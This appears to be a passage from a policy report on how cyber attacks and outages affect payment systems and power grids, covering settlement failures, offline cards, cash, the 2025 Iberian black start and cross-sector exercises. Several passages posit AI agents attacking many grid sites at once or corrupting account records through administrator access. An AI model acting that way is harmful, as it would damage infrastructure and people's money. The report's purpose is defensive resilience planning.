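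The security firm Dragos later concluded that the 2016 attackers had wanted to cause a longer disruption than they achieved. Russia's missiles and drones have done far more harm to Ukraine's electricity supply since 2022 than these intrusions did. An attacker who can use missiles has little need for a cyber attack, so the comparison applies more to governments at war than to criminals or a misbehaving agent.

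A cyber attack shut down a British power plant for four days in 2026, according to Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap*. Nozomi, which sells security products to such plants, described it as the kind of low-effort attack that a few basic defences can prevent. Small operators are easier targets, but losing one disrupts the grid less than losing a large one.

### What limits an intruder

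#### Separate networks

Power companies generally keep their office computers separate from the operational technology that runs their equipment, so an intruder who reaches email or billing should not be able to reach a control room. This helps only if the separation is complete and staff trust it. Colonial Pipeline shut down because its staff could not rely on that separation. An agent with authorised access to both networks would weaken the separation even without an attack.

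#### Protective equipment

Devices at power stations and substations measure current, voltage and frequency and disconnect equipment before it is damaged. They act without waiting for the control room, so they still work when its instructions are wrong or missing. Disconnecting equipment may cause a local power cut, but undamaged equipment can return to service within hours, whereas a major repair can take months. This protection depends on nobody having altered the devices, which is a good reason to keep agents' access to them separate from other permissions.

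#### Manual operation

Ukrainian crews restored power in 2015 by travelling to substations and operating switches by hand. Colonial Pipeline found that manual operation becomes harder as companies automate and experienced workers retire. If a whole grid collapsed, staff would need a black start, restarting the grid from power stations that can start without outside electricity.

Payment systems have no comparable manual fallback. During the euro area's 2025 settlement outage, staff could enter only a few dozen payments by hand. A shop can take cash or offline card payments, but nobody can settle a whole country's card purchases by hand. An AI agent with operational access at a payment company could therefore affect more people for longer than one with similar access at a single power station, even though payment outages rarely destroy equipment.

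#### Many separate sites

Grid operators plan for their largest power station to fail without warning, so losing one site rarely cuts off customers. An intruder would have to affect many sites at about the same time. If the chance of getting into each of ten independent sites were 50%, the chance of getting into all ten would be about one in 1,000. If AI raised the chance at each site to 90%, the chance of getting into all ten would be about 35%.

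The sites are not always independent. If all ten use the same flawed software, an attack that works at one may work at the others, and having many sites then gives much less protection. AI agents can also work on many sites at the same time, which would previously have required a large team. Companies can preserve some of this protection by using different suppliers and not letting one agent control every site.

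### Intrusion and physical damage

Michael Assante and Robert Lee, two specialists in industrial security, argued in 2015 that to cause a predictable physical effect, an attacker with access to an industrial network must also understand the particular plant and test the attack. Equipment and settings differ from plant to plant. The attacks in Ukraine and Poland support this view, because their effects were modest even though the attackers were probably well resourced.

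The argument is weaker than it was before 2026, because it assumes that engineering knowledge is scarce and slow to acquire, and AI could supply some of it. In Frenos' tests, the best models usually produced a successful plan once they had information about the target. In AISI's December test, the models carried out original security research to solve problems they had not seen before. Nobody has published a test in which a model had to gather the information itself, get past active defenders and produce a physical effect on realistic equipment. Such a test would show much better than existing ones how hard the last part still is.

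Causing confusion is also easier than causing a planned effect. An agent that does not understand a plant might shut it down by accident, or the operator might shut the plant down as a precaution, as Colonial did with its pipeline, so a company that wants to prevent a shutdown has to guard against unskilled intruders as well as expert ones.

### Official warnings

CISA has seen attackers use AI agents against US government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. Its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), states that these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change the methods or the flaws they target. According to Ampyx Cyber, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion. The centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which compromised systems or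 took them offline, but it considers most of this activity noisy enough to detect.

Intrusions also seem to be increasing. Ampyx Cyber cites a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, most of which saw between 30% and 100% more breaches in October than in the same period of 2025 or the rest of 2026. The survey cannot show how much of the increase AI caused.

Financial authorities are more worried about several companies failing together. The ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It called on operators of important payment and settlement systems to review their defences thoroughly. It expects AI to help defenders too, but only gradually over the next few years. In an August letter to G20 finance ministers, FSB chair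 Andrew Bailey described AI's effect on cyber risk as the most immediate threat to global financial stability.

Banco de España, Spain's central bank, warned against alarmism in *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (spring 2026). It argued that isolated attacks are unlikely to threaten the financial system, and that a crisis would require severe and prolonged attacks on several banks at once or on suppliers that many of them share. It also pointed out that Anthropic's claims about Mythos had not been independently confirmed. AISI's later tests have removed much of the doubt about what the models can do, but the bank's argument about what it would take to cause a crisis still stands.

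These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because they address different threats. CISA and the British agency were describing attacks already under way, most of which good basic security can still stop. The ESRB was mainly concerned with what stronger models could do to many banks at the same time. Both threats are reasons to fix old flaws quickly, but only the ESRB's concern requires authorities to prepare for several large institutions failing together.

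The European Central Bank told the euro area's largest banks, which it supervises, to produce action plans by 31 October 2026. On 3 December, Clancy reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on big technology companies' poor record of fixing flaws (*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, 2026).

Utilities may find it harder than banks to pay for better defences, because regulators limit which costs they can recover from customers. OpenAI, which made this point to Mak, had a commercial interest in the problem because it was offering power companies its own security services. But the constraint is real, and it is tightest at small utilities, which often have few security staff.

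## How payments continue and recover after a failure

When a settlement system fails, its operator can switch to a second site, open an emergency system or extend the working day, and central banks can lend to banks that run short of money. Shops can take card payments offline, and households can use cash. These fallbacks work fairly well for broken equipment and outages of a few days, but they help much less when the records are wrong or when an outage lasts longer than the cash in cash machines.

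### Second sites and the two-hour target

In 2012 central banks and securities regulators agreed on international principles for financial market infrastructures, which include the main settlement systems and clearing houses. Each operator must have a second site and a plan that aims to restart critical computers within two hours of a disruption. The plan must also let the operator complete settlement by the end of the day of the disruption, even in extreme circumstances.

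T2, the euro RTGS system, missed the two-hour recovery target by almost six hours in February 2025, but it settled most of the queued payments that night. An ECB official told Reuters that the failed hardware had several backups and that the ECB was investigating why they had not taken over, TimesLIVE reported. The ECB had recently finished overhauling the system and its crisis procedures after a series of outages in 2020.

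The same weakness may exist elsewhere. CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of PFMI* (2021), a review by the two international bodies behind the principles, examined 38 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions. Almost all of them said their plans met the two-hour recovery target, but the reviewers doubted that many could do so after a major disruption. A few aimed for three or four hours. A small number had no backup method for processing urgent payments, and some of the others had only a paper-based one.

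An operator's two sites were anywhere from 300 metres to more than 500 kilometres apart, and most pairs were within 25 kilometres. One operator explained that a short distance lets staff reach the second site within two hours. But the same flood or blackout could then keep staff away from both sites. The operators answered before the pandemic, during which many learned to run their systems remotely, so staffing is probably less of a problem now.

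A distant backup site does not protect against faulty software that runs at both sites. According to *Operational matters*, an ECB presentation (Körner, 2026), T2 slowed down in November 2025 because an update meant to make its log records easier to read used too much processing capacity. A software update also caused T2's two short outages in the summer of 2026. Switching sites would probably not have helped if both sites had the same update.

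CPMI-IOSCO's voluntary guidance, the *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), describes a second site that does the essential work with different technology, ideally including different hardware, software and suppliers. Such a site is more likely to survive a fault or attack that disables the main one. But it costs more, is harder to test and may lack some functions. Staff also have more chances to make mistakes because they have to maintain two different systems.

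### Emergency systems and longer days

If neither site can run T2, the euro area's central banks can open a separate emergency system, ECONS II. They tested it with real payments from 9:00 to 15:00 on 11 March 2026 while T2 ran normally. The most important participants had to take part, as did smaller ones that send very critical payments. The test included payments for CLS, which settles foreign-exchange trades between banks, and Danish banks made payments in kroner.

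The ECB had already held one of these trials in 2024 and had scheduled another for 12 March 2025, two weeks after the T2 outage (ECB, 2025). Yet only a few dozen payments went through the emergency system during that outage. On an average day in 2025, T2 settled about 431,000 euro payments, nearly 30,000 of which banks had marked as urgent. The emergency system can therefore protect a few payments that other systems are waiting for, but it cannot replace T2. In its review of the outage, the ECB called for reminding banks which payments the emergency system accepts and in what order.

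Operators can also give banks more time by keeping the main system open late. T2 stayed open until midnight on the day of the outage, but many banks could not easily keep their own systems running that late. The ECB later asked T2 and T2S participants how late they could keep their systems running without significant effort. Körner (2026), in *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays*, reported 107 replies, in which ten participants said they could not go beyond the usual 18:00 close. About 60% could continue until at least 22:00, but only about a third could go past midnight.

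The ECB is calculating how long banks and central banks would need to complete the day's critical payments on ECONS II, and now plans to count back from 22:00 to set the latest time to start preparing to use it. If they needed five hours, managers would have to start preparing by 17:00. On the day of the 2025 outage, technicians finished switching to T2's backup at 17:15. With that deadline, managers would have begun closing the day on the emergency system just before the main one recovered. Waiting for the repair would have been better that day, but nobody could have known that at 17:00.

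### Central bank loans

Central banks can also lend to banks that run short because another bank has stopped paying them, as in the ring of three banks described earlier. T2 does this automatically by letting a bank overdraw its account during the day, without interest, against securities or other assets it has pledged to the central bank. The bank must repay by the end of the day.

These credit lines averaged €2.16 trillion in total at the end of 2025, according to the ECB's annual report. That is more than the €1.93 trillion that T2 settled on an average day, but the total does not show whether the banks most likely to run short have the largest credit lines.

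Loans within the day also depend on the missing money arriving by evening. If the failed bank still can't pay by then, the borrower has to replace the loan with an overnight one, which carries interest. Settlement systems can also temporarily relax their own rules, for example by not requiring banks to put money in beforehand. The toolkit recommends agreeing on and testing such measures in advance, because they increase the loss if a bank turns out to be insolvent.

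In June 2025, the euro area replaced its national systems for managing pledged assets with a single system. Banks can now use assets across borders more easily, but a fault in it could restrict borrowing in every euro country at once.

### When the records are wrong

Second sites, late closing and loans all rely on correct account records, and a backup that copies every change immediately also copies false ones. Heli Snellman, an adviser at the Bank of Finland, warned that an attack that distorted records of people's debts and assets would be worse than one that only interrupted payments (Snellman, in *Payments must be smooth under all circumstances*).

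Staff then have to find the latest copy made before the records went wrong. They can restore that copy and process every later payment again, or correct the errors in the live records. Correcting live records is quicker when the damage is small, but staff have to work with data that nobody fully trusts. Suppose a fault starts changing balances at 10:00 and staff notice at 15:00. If the system handles 40,000 payments an hour, restoring the 10:00 copy means processing 200,000 payments again and checking the results against the banks' own records.

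Staff can't do any of this until they know when the errors began, so the two-hour target is least realistic when data has been corrupted. CPMI-IOSCO acknowledges that meeting the target would probably depend on the data being intact. The toolkit also warns that a system that restarts quickly after an attack may still have the weakness that let the attacker in.

Operators can keep older copies in storage where nobody, not even a system administrator, can alter or delete them before a set date. An AI agent with an administrator's permissions could then damage the live records but not the locked copies. Locked copies would not help if the agent had introduced errors before they were made. The toolkit therefore suggests keeping a log of what each AI system received, produced and did, including when a person overruled it. The log would help staff work out when the errors began.

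#### Protected copies and emergency banks

American banks can keep protected copies of account records through Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit organisation that the financial industry set up after joint cyber exercises in 2015. Each night, a participating bank converts its most important records to a standard format, encrypts them and stores them separately from its own network. If the bank's systems fail, it can restore the records on a platform chosen beforehand, so customers can see their balances and use basic services.

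If a bank copies its data every night at midnight and loses the originals at 15:00, it has to reconstruct 15 hours of transactions. The central bank, card networks and other banks have records of payments that passed through them, but a transfer between two customers of the failed bank may exist only in the lost data and on the customers' phones. Copying transactions more often would leave less to reconstruct, but connecting to the main network more often would also give an attacker more chances to reach the copies.

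Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, is developing a Dormant Emergency Bank under a plan announced in December 2025 (O'Dwyer, 2026, *Denmark Readies Emergency Reserve Bank to Fight Cyberattacks*). If a cyber attack paralysed a major bank, the emergency bank would open so that people could keep using their cards, receiving their salaries and transferring money.

Such a bank could also protect other banks. If it could use the failed bank's money at the central bank to make payments for that bank's customers, it would relieve much of the shortage that the New York Fed's simulation found. But it would need recent and correct balances for every customer, and a store of such data from several banks would attract attackers. The emergency bank does not yet exist, so the governor's expectation that society would continue to "function normally" seems optimistic.

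Similarly, a 2022 Finnish law already provides for reserve accounts that people could use for basic payments if their bank's systems failed in a serious emergency.

### Offline card payments

A card's chip can approve purchases offline, within preset limits. Several European countries have national plans based on this option, mostly for essential goods, and some plans are further along than others.

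| Country | What the plan covers | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Physical cards, for up to seven days | In operation since July 2026 |
| Denmark | Physical cards and phone wallets, for up to seven days | Due to cover grocery chains and pharmacies fully by the end of 2026 |
| Switzerland | Chip-and-PIN cards, mainly for food, medicine and fuel | Broad use expected by the end of 2027 |
| Lithuania | Offline payments and cash services from selected banks | Rules ready in case the country mobilises for war |

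Swiss banks have committed about 16.5 million cards, nearly two for every resident, to a scheme for offline payments, according to *Offline card payments for a resilient payment system* (2026) by FONES, the government office responsible for essential supplies. Card issuers and terminal makers still have to change their systems before shops can use the scheme.

The Baltic states are preparing for attacks on cables and power lines as well as for technical faults. Lithuania's central bank has rules for choosing which banks would provide services during a mobilisation, according to Kauno diena's *Ar bankai pasiruošę veikti kritinėmis sąlygomis?* (2026). A technology expert told the newspaper that banks need to test their written plans in practice. Estonia's and Latvia's preparations include offline card payments for essentials. *Estonia readies banks for infrastructure attacks, deputy says* (Thiffault,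 2026) reported that authorities across the region were strengthening payment systems against power and telecoms outages. Norway's national debit scheme, BankAxept, has a backup mode for shops that lose their connection.

#### Who bears the losses

A card issuer cannot check the customer's balance during an offline purchase, or block a card that somebody has just reported stolen. If a million people each spent €300 offline in a week, issuers would have approved €300 million of purchases without checking balances. If 1% of that was never repaid, they would lose €3 million, which is modest compared with the benefit of letting a million people buy food. Deliberate fraud could raise the loss considerably.

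Customers can overspend without committing fraud. Two cards on one account have separate chips, and neither chip has a record of what the other has approved. A couple with €200 in a joint account could each spend €200 in good faith. Issuers can reduce the risk by lowering the limits, but poorer households may then be unable to buy enough for a week.

The shop also has to wait for its money. Federal Reserve staff wrote in 2024 that they had found no fully offline digital payment systems in operation (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). Some services sold as offline only record a purchase and need a connection to complete the payment. National card schemes work this way too. A supermarket that sells €100,000 of goods a day by card would be owed €700,000 after seven days offline, and its suppliers might want payment before that money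 arrives. If a terminal broke before sending its stored records, the shop might lose the money for those purchases.

### Cash

Cash needs no approval from a bank, so people can use it when both cards and telecoms fail. Mäder, Meyer and colleagues (*Cash saves the day*, Swiss National Bank working paper, 2026) studied a day when card payments failed across Switzerland at one major retailer. They used earlier data to forecast what each shop would have taken by card that day, and how much people would have withdrawn from each cash machine, without the failure. They then compared these forecasts with what happened in each district to estimate how many extra withdrawals the lost card payments caused.

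People made about 11 extra withdrawals for every 100 lost card payments, and withdrew about 68 more francs for every 100 francs in lost card payments. Each extra withdrawal was therefore worth roughly six ordinary card purchases, much more than people needed for one shopping trip. The researchers found only limited evidence that customers went to competing shops and paid by card there.

The 68 francs measure withdrawals, so cash may have saved more or less than 68% of the lost sales. Some of the withdrawn money probably stayed in people's wallets or paid for things elsewhere, and the study did not count customers who paid with cash they already had. The power was on and the cash machines were working, so the study is good evidence about a card outage but weak evidence about a blackout, which stops most cash machines.

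Alvarez and colleagues are studying whether advice given before an outage can help people. They sent guidance on preparing for emergencies to about half of a panel of American households, then tracked what all the households bought during the hurricane season. The results should show whether keeping more cash helps people maintain their spending after a storm, as they believe.

#### Keeping the machines full

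Besides power, a cash machine needs a connection to the bank, a working system to approve withdrawals, regular cash deliveries and physical protection, according to Kauno diena. A machine holding €100,000 would last five days at normal withdrawals of €20,000 a day, but less than two days if withdrawals tripled in a crisis. Cash deliveries need fuel, staff and open roads, which a long blackout or a storm may disrupt, as Hurricane Maria did in Puerto Rico.

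Ukraine's network of more than 2,370 bank branches with their own power addresses several of these problems. Customers can use other banks' machines there, so a failure at any one bank affects them less. The Lithuanian newspaper article includes a similar proposal for banks to agree in advance to make it easier for customers to use other banks' machines in a crisis and to suspend the fees.

About 30 million people live in government-held areas of Ukraine, roughly 12,700 for each such branch. If one in five came once a week, each branch would serve about 360 people a day. At two minutes per customer, three cash machines could handle that comfortably. If everyone came within two days, each branch would face more than 6,000 people a day, and most would leave without money. The branches therefore work best when people still make most purchases by card, as they do in Ukraine.

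### How prepared central banks think they are

Few central banks think their country's offline payments could cover a long outage. OMFIF, a central banking think tank, and Giesecke+Devrient, a German maker of banknotes and payment technology, published a survey of 25 central banks on 1 December 2026. More than 70% said a day-long failure of their country's biggest payment provider would be a critical or significant danger to the financial system. Only two (8%) said offline payments would be widely available. The rest were split about evenly between those with no offline payments and those with only limited or private ones, according to Jones (2026), in *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques*, a Reuters article.

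Tronco reports that 71% of survey respondents listed offline payments among the problems that most need government action. The report also warns that, as people use less cash, the remaining cash machines and delivery networks may be unable to meet a sudden rise in demand.

The publishers have an interest in some of the solutions. In Giesecke+Devrient's *Report by G+D and OMFIF* (2025), they urged central banks to start issuing digital currencies, and the new report recommends digital currencies that work offline. This is a reason for caution about the recommendation, but less reason to doubt the answers about existing offline payments, which fit the slow progress of national schemes.

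The central banks' answers about financial stability are opinions about an event that few of them have experienced. Canada lost its debit card network for most of a day in July 2022 without a financial crisis, though credit cards still worked in many shops. The threat would be greater if debit cards, credit cards and transfers all failed together, or if people began to doubt their balances. Some customers would then probably want to withdraw all their money, and a cash network built for ordinary demand could not supply it.

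## How power is restored, and how banks and utilities plan together

Offline cards and cash have to last until the power returns, which can take most of a day or longer after a total blackout. Most power stations cannot restart on their own, because their pumps, fans and control computers run on electricity from the grid. Restarting a grid after a total blackout, called a black start, therefore begins with the few stations that can.

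### A black start, step by step

Hydroelectric stations are best suited to restarting a grid after a blackout. A battery or small diesel generator can open the valves and run the controls, and falling water then turns the turbines. The station energises a short stretch of line and supplies a few nearby customers, forming a small separate grid that engineers call an island.

Reconnecting customers can easily destabilise an island. If it produces 100 megawatts and the grid operator reconnects a district that draws 20, output has to rise by a fifth within seconds, or the frequency falls and protective equipment may shut the island down. The same district would add less than 0.01% to demand on the whole continental European grid. On an island, operators therefore reconnect customers in small blocks and let the frequency settle each time. A district often draws more than usual at first, because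 its fridges, heaters and pumps all start together.

As the island grows, it can power the pumps and fans of larger stations, usually gas-fired, and the operator can use their output to reconnect more customers. Staff eventually join neighbouring islands, but they must first match the islands' frequencies and bring their alternating currents into step, because a badly timed connection can damage equipment or shut both islands down.

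A neighbouring grid that still has power can speed up recovery by sending electricity across the border and holding the frequency steady while the dead network restarts.

### The Iberian restart

Spain and Portugal used both methods on 28 and 29 April 2025. The times below are in Spanish local time. They come from a preliminary sequence that ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, published within two weeks, and from the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, which added detail.

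| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid collapses |
| 12:44 | A first line from France brings power into Spain |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | Spain reconnects its first customers, who draw 31 megawatts |
| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants confirm an outside supply for their own equipment |
| 15:14 | The first large fuel-burning unit connects |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start stations get going, after failed attempts |
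| 18:36 | A first line from Spain brings power into Portugal |
| 19:32 to 19:53 | The main Spanish islands join up |
| 00:22 | Portugal's high-voltage network is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's high-voltage network is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

The Spanish plan called for islands in seven zones, starting from hydroelectric stations, and Power Peak Digest reported that eight islands were running by 15:30. But the three main ones relied on France or Morocco. Reconnecting the first half of Spanish demand took at least ten hours, and the second half took less than nine, because by then many more stations were running.

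The final report, by 49 experts from European regulators and grid operators, appeared in March 2026. It put the longest outages at 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). The figure of about 22 hours for some areas given above is probably higher because some streets can still lack power after the high-voltage network is live again. Spanish distribution companies, which run the local lines, were still reporting their last reconnections at midday on 29 April.

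One of the panel's leaders called the recovery "quite rapid", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. That seems fair compared with Britain's target, which takes effect at the end of 2026, of being able to restore 60% of demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days. But the Iberian operators had two neighbouring grids that still had power, the weather was mild, and they did not have to rebuild a storm-damaged network first. A bank that plans its generator fuel around the 2025 timetable would be assuming similarly favourable conditions.

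### What slowed the restart

Some black-start stations failed to start, and some islands collapsed after they had formed. Attempts to restart from local stations failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. The link from Morocco also dropped out unexpectedly, and operators had to restart the southern island.

Solar power made the islands harder to balance. When an operator reconnects a district, the rooftop panels there may start generating again within minutes, and the operator cannot see or control most of them. An operator who expected 20 megawatts of extra demand may get much less, or even a surplus. The experts therefore want clear rules for reconnecting solar panels during a restart.

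Poor communications also slowed the restoration. The high-voltage grid operators' phone systems kept working, but voice systems failed at distribution companies and power stations. *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas incidente*, by Spain's energy and competition regulator, CNMC, reports that some distribution companies had trouble controlling their equipment remotely. Staff have to drive to any substation that does not respond to remote commands.

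The panel recommended at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not depend on public phone networks. EU rules had required grid companies and important power stations to have 24 hours of backup for voice calls since December 2022. The failures in 2025 therefore suggest that some of them did not comply or had never tested the equipment under realistic conditions. The panel also recommended realistic black-start tests and joint training of grid companies and power stations at least every three years. Its recommendations are voluntary. Spain has separately ordered the CNMC to inspect the restart capabilities of every company involved.

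### What a restart needs from outside the grid

Besides communications, a restart needs fuel and people. Substations and control rooms run on batteries and diesel generators until the grid returns, and gas-fired stations need gas, which may come through pipelines with electric compressors. Crews must reach sites that no longer respond, on roads where the traffic lights are out.

No step in the Iberian restart required a payment first. Spanish rules oblige certain stations to take part in a restart, so the grid operator could give them orders without buying their services beforehand. It suspended the electricity market and told traders late on the morning of 29 April that normal scheduling would resume for 30 April. Crews and diesel suppliers can usually work that long before being paid.

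Several years of underpaying power stations would probably harm a restart more than a bank outage on the day of the blackout. Owners have to maintain and test equipment that they may never use, and those who earn nothing for this have little reason to do it well. Spain is drafting rules to pay the stations that start power islands.

### Who gets power first

Power stations get electricity back before almost everyone else. Nuclear plants need it for cooling even when they are shut down, and an outside supply is safer than their diesel generators. In Spain the grid operator secured an outside supply for all the nuclear plants within two and a quarter hours.

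At first, when ordinary customers get power back depends more on where they are than on how important they are. Spain's first 31 megawatts went to an area next to the French border, where the first power arrived. Local networks also limit which customers a company can reconnect first, because one cable may supply a hospital, a bank branch and several hundred homes, and the company generally has to reconnect them together.

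EU rules require grid operators' restart plans to list high-priority users and set the terms for reconnecting them. National authorities approve these lists but rarely publish the names, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a particular bank, phone company or data centre has priority. The Spanish government's timeline covers nuclear plants, islands and regions, and mentions no priority for banks, phone companies or data centres.

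A priority list protects only the sites on it. During the 2021 Texas storm, grid companies cut power to many gas wells and processing plants that had never registered as critical, which left some gas-fired power stations short of fuel. A card processor that moves to a new building could also lose its priority if the new address isn't registered.

Large data centres are also hard to supply from a newly restarted island of the grid. A data centre that draws 300 megawatts needs almost ten times as much power as the first group of customers Spain reconnected, and a sudden change in its demand could black out the island again. Operators therefore have a practical reason to reconnect data centres late, provided that the centres' backup generators work and their fuel lasts.

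To restore card payments, mobile phone networks should get power back before bank head offices, which had their own power during the Iberian blackout. With only the four hours of backup that Chile requires, base stations would have lost power at 16:33, before Portugal's second black-start station was running.

### Exercises in the financial sector

British banks have rehearsed the financial equivalent of a black start. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) announced an exercise in which a "major infrastructure failure" would force the whole financial sector to shut down and restart. The Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority, the trade body UK Finance and financial firms took part.

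Order matters in a financial restart too. Banks must agree on which payments settled before the shutdown, or some customers will pay twice and others not at all. The RTGS system also has to open before the netting systems can settle their balances.

The announcement describes the scenario in broad terms and lists no electricity or telecoms company among the partners, so we can't tell how the exercise treated the return of power. A bank can rehearse a restart well by assuming that electricity comes back at a set hour, but this leaves out the hardest part, which is not knowing when it will come back.

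An earlier British exercise, in 2018, had a narrower scenario, in which a cyber attack hit the financial sector after a long outage at one very large bank. Twenty-nine financial firms and market infrastructures took part with the Treasury and regulators. The authorities published high-level findings, according to Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019).

In the United States, the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, runs a series of exercises called Quantum Dawn. Its scenarios have included ransomware and, in 2023, the loss of an important supplier. Losing a supplier is more like a power failure than a cyber attack on a single bank is, because many firms lose the same service at once. However, the participants are still mainly from the financial sector.

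### Exercises on the grid

NERC organises GridEx, the largest security exercise for the North American grid, every two years. In November 2023 more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations practised restoring the grid after severe cyber and physical attacks, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. Gas and telecoms companies took part alongside the electricity industry and the US and Canadian governments.

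Executives came closer to the subject of money in a separate discussion. Their recommendations included better options for keeping voice and data links working and better rules for running the system when energy markets face prolonged disruption, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. Australia's market suspension in 2022 shows why such rules matter.

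The next exercise, on 18 and 19 November 2025, drew more than 370 organisations, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025), which represents publicly owned utilities. Participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose 70%, which is useful because their equipment is often the last link to the customer.

The GridEx VIII scenario involved a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). NERC released a report on the lessons from the exercise in March 2026. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that a NERC official named gas, water and telecoms as examples of other industries that had joined in. Banks were not among the examples, although some may have taken part.

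### Planning across both sectors

South Africa has published the clearest evidence of banks and the power industry planning for the same blackout. Its central bank has prepared for a regional or national grid failure since 2015, according to Moonstone's *Sarb has been planning for a possible total grid failure since 2015*. It plans through a forum that one of its deputy governors chairs, with the finance ministry, the financial regulator and industry bodies as members. The South African Reserve Bank's *SARB statement on the role of the Financial Sector Contingency Forum* (2023) calls such a failure unlikely and says that having a plan does not mean the bank expects one.

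The planning became more urgent in 2023, when Eskom, the national power company, was cutting off areas in rotation for hours at a time because it could not meet demand. *Fearing three-week blackout, banks ramp up contingency plans* (Mail & Guardian, 2023) reports that the central bank and Eskom met to discuss the risks of a full blackout. Banks built on the backup arrangements they already used for the rotating cuts. Those cuts had given them practice that few European banks have, but only with outages that end on schedule. The three-week blackout they feared would last three times as long as the Swedish and Danish offline card schemes are meant to cover.

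Deputy Governor Kuben Naidoo said regulators were also working with telecoms companies, diesel suppliers and retailers, and planning an orderly closing and reopening of the financial markets, according to Engineering News' *South Africa plans for payments continuity if power grid buckles*. This list covers most of what failed in Spain two years later, including the shops. In November 2023 the forum was still planning for a complete shutdown, which a central bank economist called "improbable but not impossible" (Freight News' *Reserve Bank warns of possible power grid collapse* (2023)). The public statements give no test results, so it is unclear how well the arrangements would work.

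The United States also has standing groups that include both financial and energy companies. Executives from electricity, finance and telecoms companies formed a working group with federal departments in 2018, and in 2020 a risk-analysis centre founded by large banks expanded to include energy companies. A separate federal programme lets important organisations, including banks, register their phone and data lines for priority repair, but it does not help restore their electricity.

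Published evidence suggests that banks and utilities have mostly rehearsed recovery separately. British banks rehearsed a restart with financial partners, and North American utilities rehearsed one with gas and telecoms companies. A fuller joint exercise may have taken place in private, since organisers have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker.

In a shared test, all the organisations would work through the same blackout on the same timeline. For example, a bank might have generator fuel for 24 hours, a diesel supplier that needs working phones to take orders, and a phone company whose batteries last four hours. In a 30-hour blackout, the bank would have to arrange its next delivery within the first four hours, before anyone knows how long the power will be off. An exercise within one sector can easily miss this, because each organisation can assume that the others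 are coping.

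## Which failures could spread from one system to the other

A failure in one system spreads to another when it lasts longer than the other system's backup. A bank with generator fuel for 24 hours keeps working through a 16-hour blackout, but stops during a 30-hour one unless more fuel arrives. This explains most of the outages described so far, and why power cuts disrupt payments much more easily than payment failures disrupt the power supply.

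### Comparing outages with backup

| What failed | What relied on it | Backup | Length of the outage | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains power, Spain, 2025 | Card terminals | About 24 hours in use | Up to about 22 hours | Hardly, as far as the terminals went |
| Mains power, Spain, 2025 | Most cash machines | 10 to 20 minutes | Up to about 22 hours | Yes |
| Mains power, Spain, 2025 | Card processors and main banks' head offices | Longer than the blackout, but nobody has published the limit | Up to about 22 hours | No |
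| Mains power, London, 2026 | A cloud data centre that banks used | Batteries only, because the generators did not start | About 80 minutes | Yes |
| Euro settlement, 2025 | Daily payments on power futures | Usually until the next day | Nearly 8 hours | No reported effect |
| Euro settlement, 2025 | Payments for delivered power | Days or weeks | Nearly 8 hours | No reported effect |

A card purchase needs several things to work at once, so purchases stop when any one of them runs out of backup power. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, reported in *Blackout in the west of the EU* that the Bank of Spain had suggested card activity fell during the Iberian blackout because shops' equipment was running out of battery. Cremades and colleagues later found that the shops mostly lacked backup for their tills and scales, not for their terminals.

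The length of an outage also has to include the time a service needs to restart. In the London cloud outage, restarting took hours longer than restoring the power.

When payments fail, power traders fall back mostly on time and credit. A trader in Texas has two banking days to provide missing collateral, enough to cover an eight-hour settlement outage. A three-day outage would outlast that deadline, and ERCOT would have to decide whether to relax its rules. In a power cut, a cash machine shuts down when its battery runs out, without anyone having to make a decision.

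The test cannot predict what happens when records are wrong, because backup systems may copy the errors. It also doesn't cover a fault that reaches both systems through a shared supplier, since neither system's failure then causes the other's.

### Models of networks that depend on each other

Physicists have studied more abstractly how failures spread between networks. The best-known model comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2010. The model has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them, each made of points, called nodes, with random links between them. Every node is paired with exactly one node in the other network, and the two depend on each other.

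A node works only if its partner in the other network works and the node itself belongs to its own network's main cluster, the one large group of connected nodes. If some nodes fail, others lose their connection to the main cluster and stop too. Their partners in the second network then stop, which cuts off more nodes there, and those failures stop more nodes in the first network.

If each node has four links on average and half of the nodes fail at random, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues give the following sequence.

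| Stage | Share of nodes still working |
|---|---|
| Half of the nodes fail | 50% |
| Nodes cut off in the first network stop | 40% |
| Nodes cut off in the second network stop | 25% |
| More nodes in the first network stop | 13% |
| No main cluster is left in the second network | 0% |

A single network would have stopped losing nodes at 40%. With the second network attached, nothing survives.

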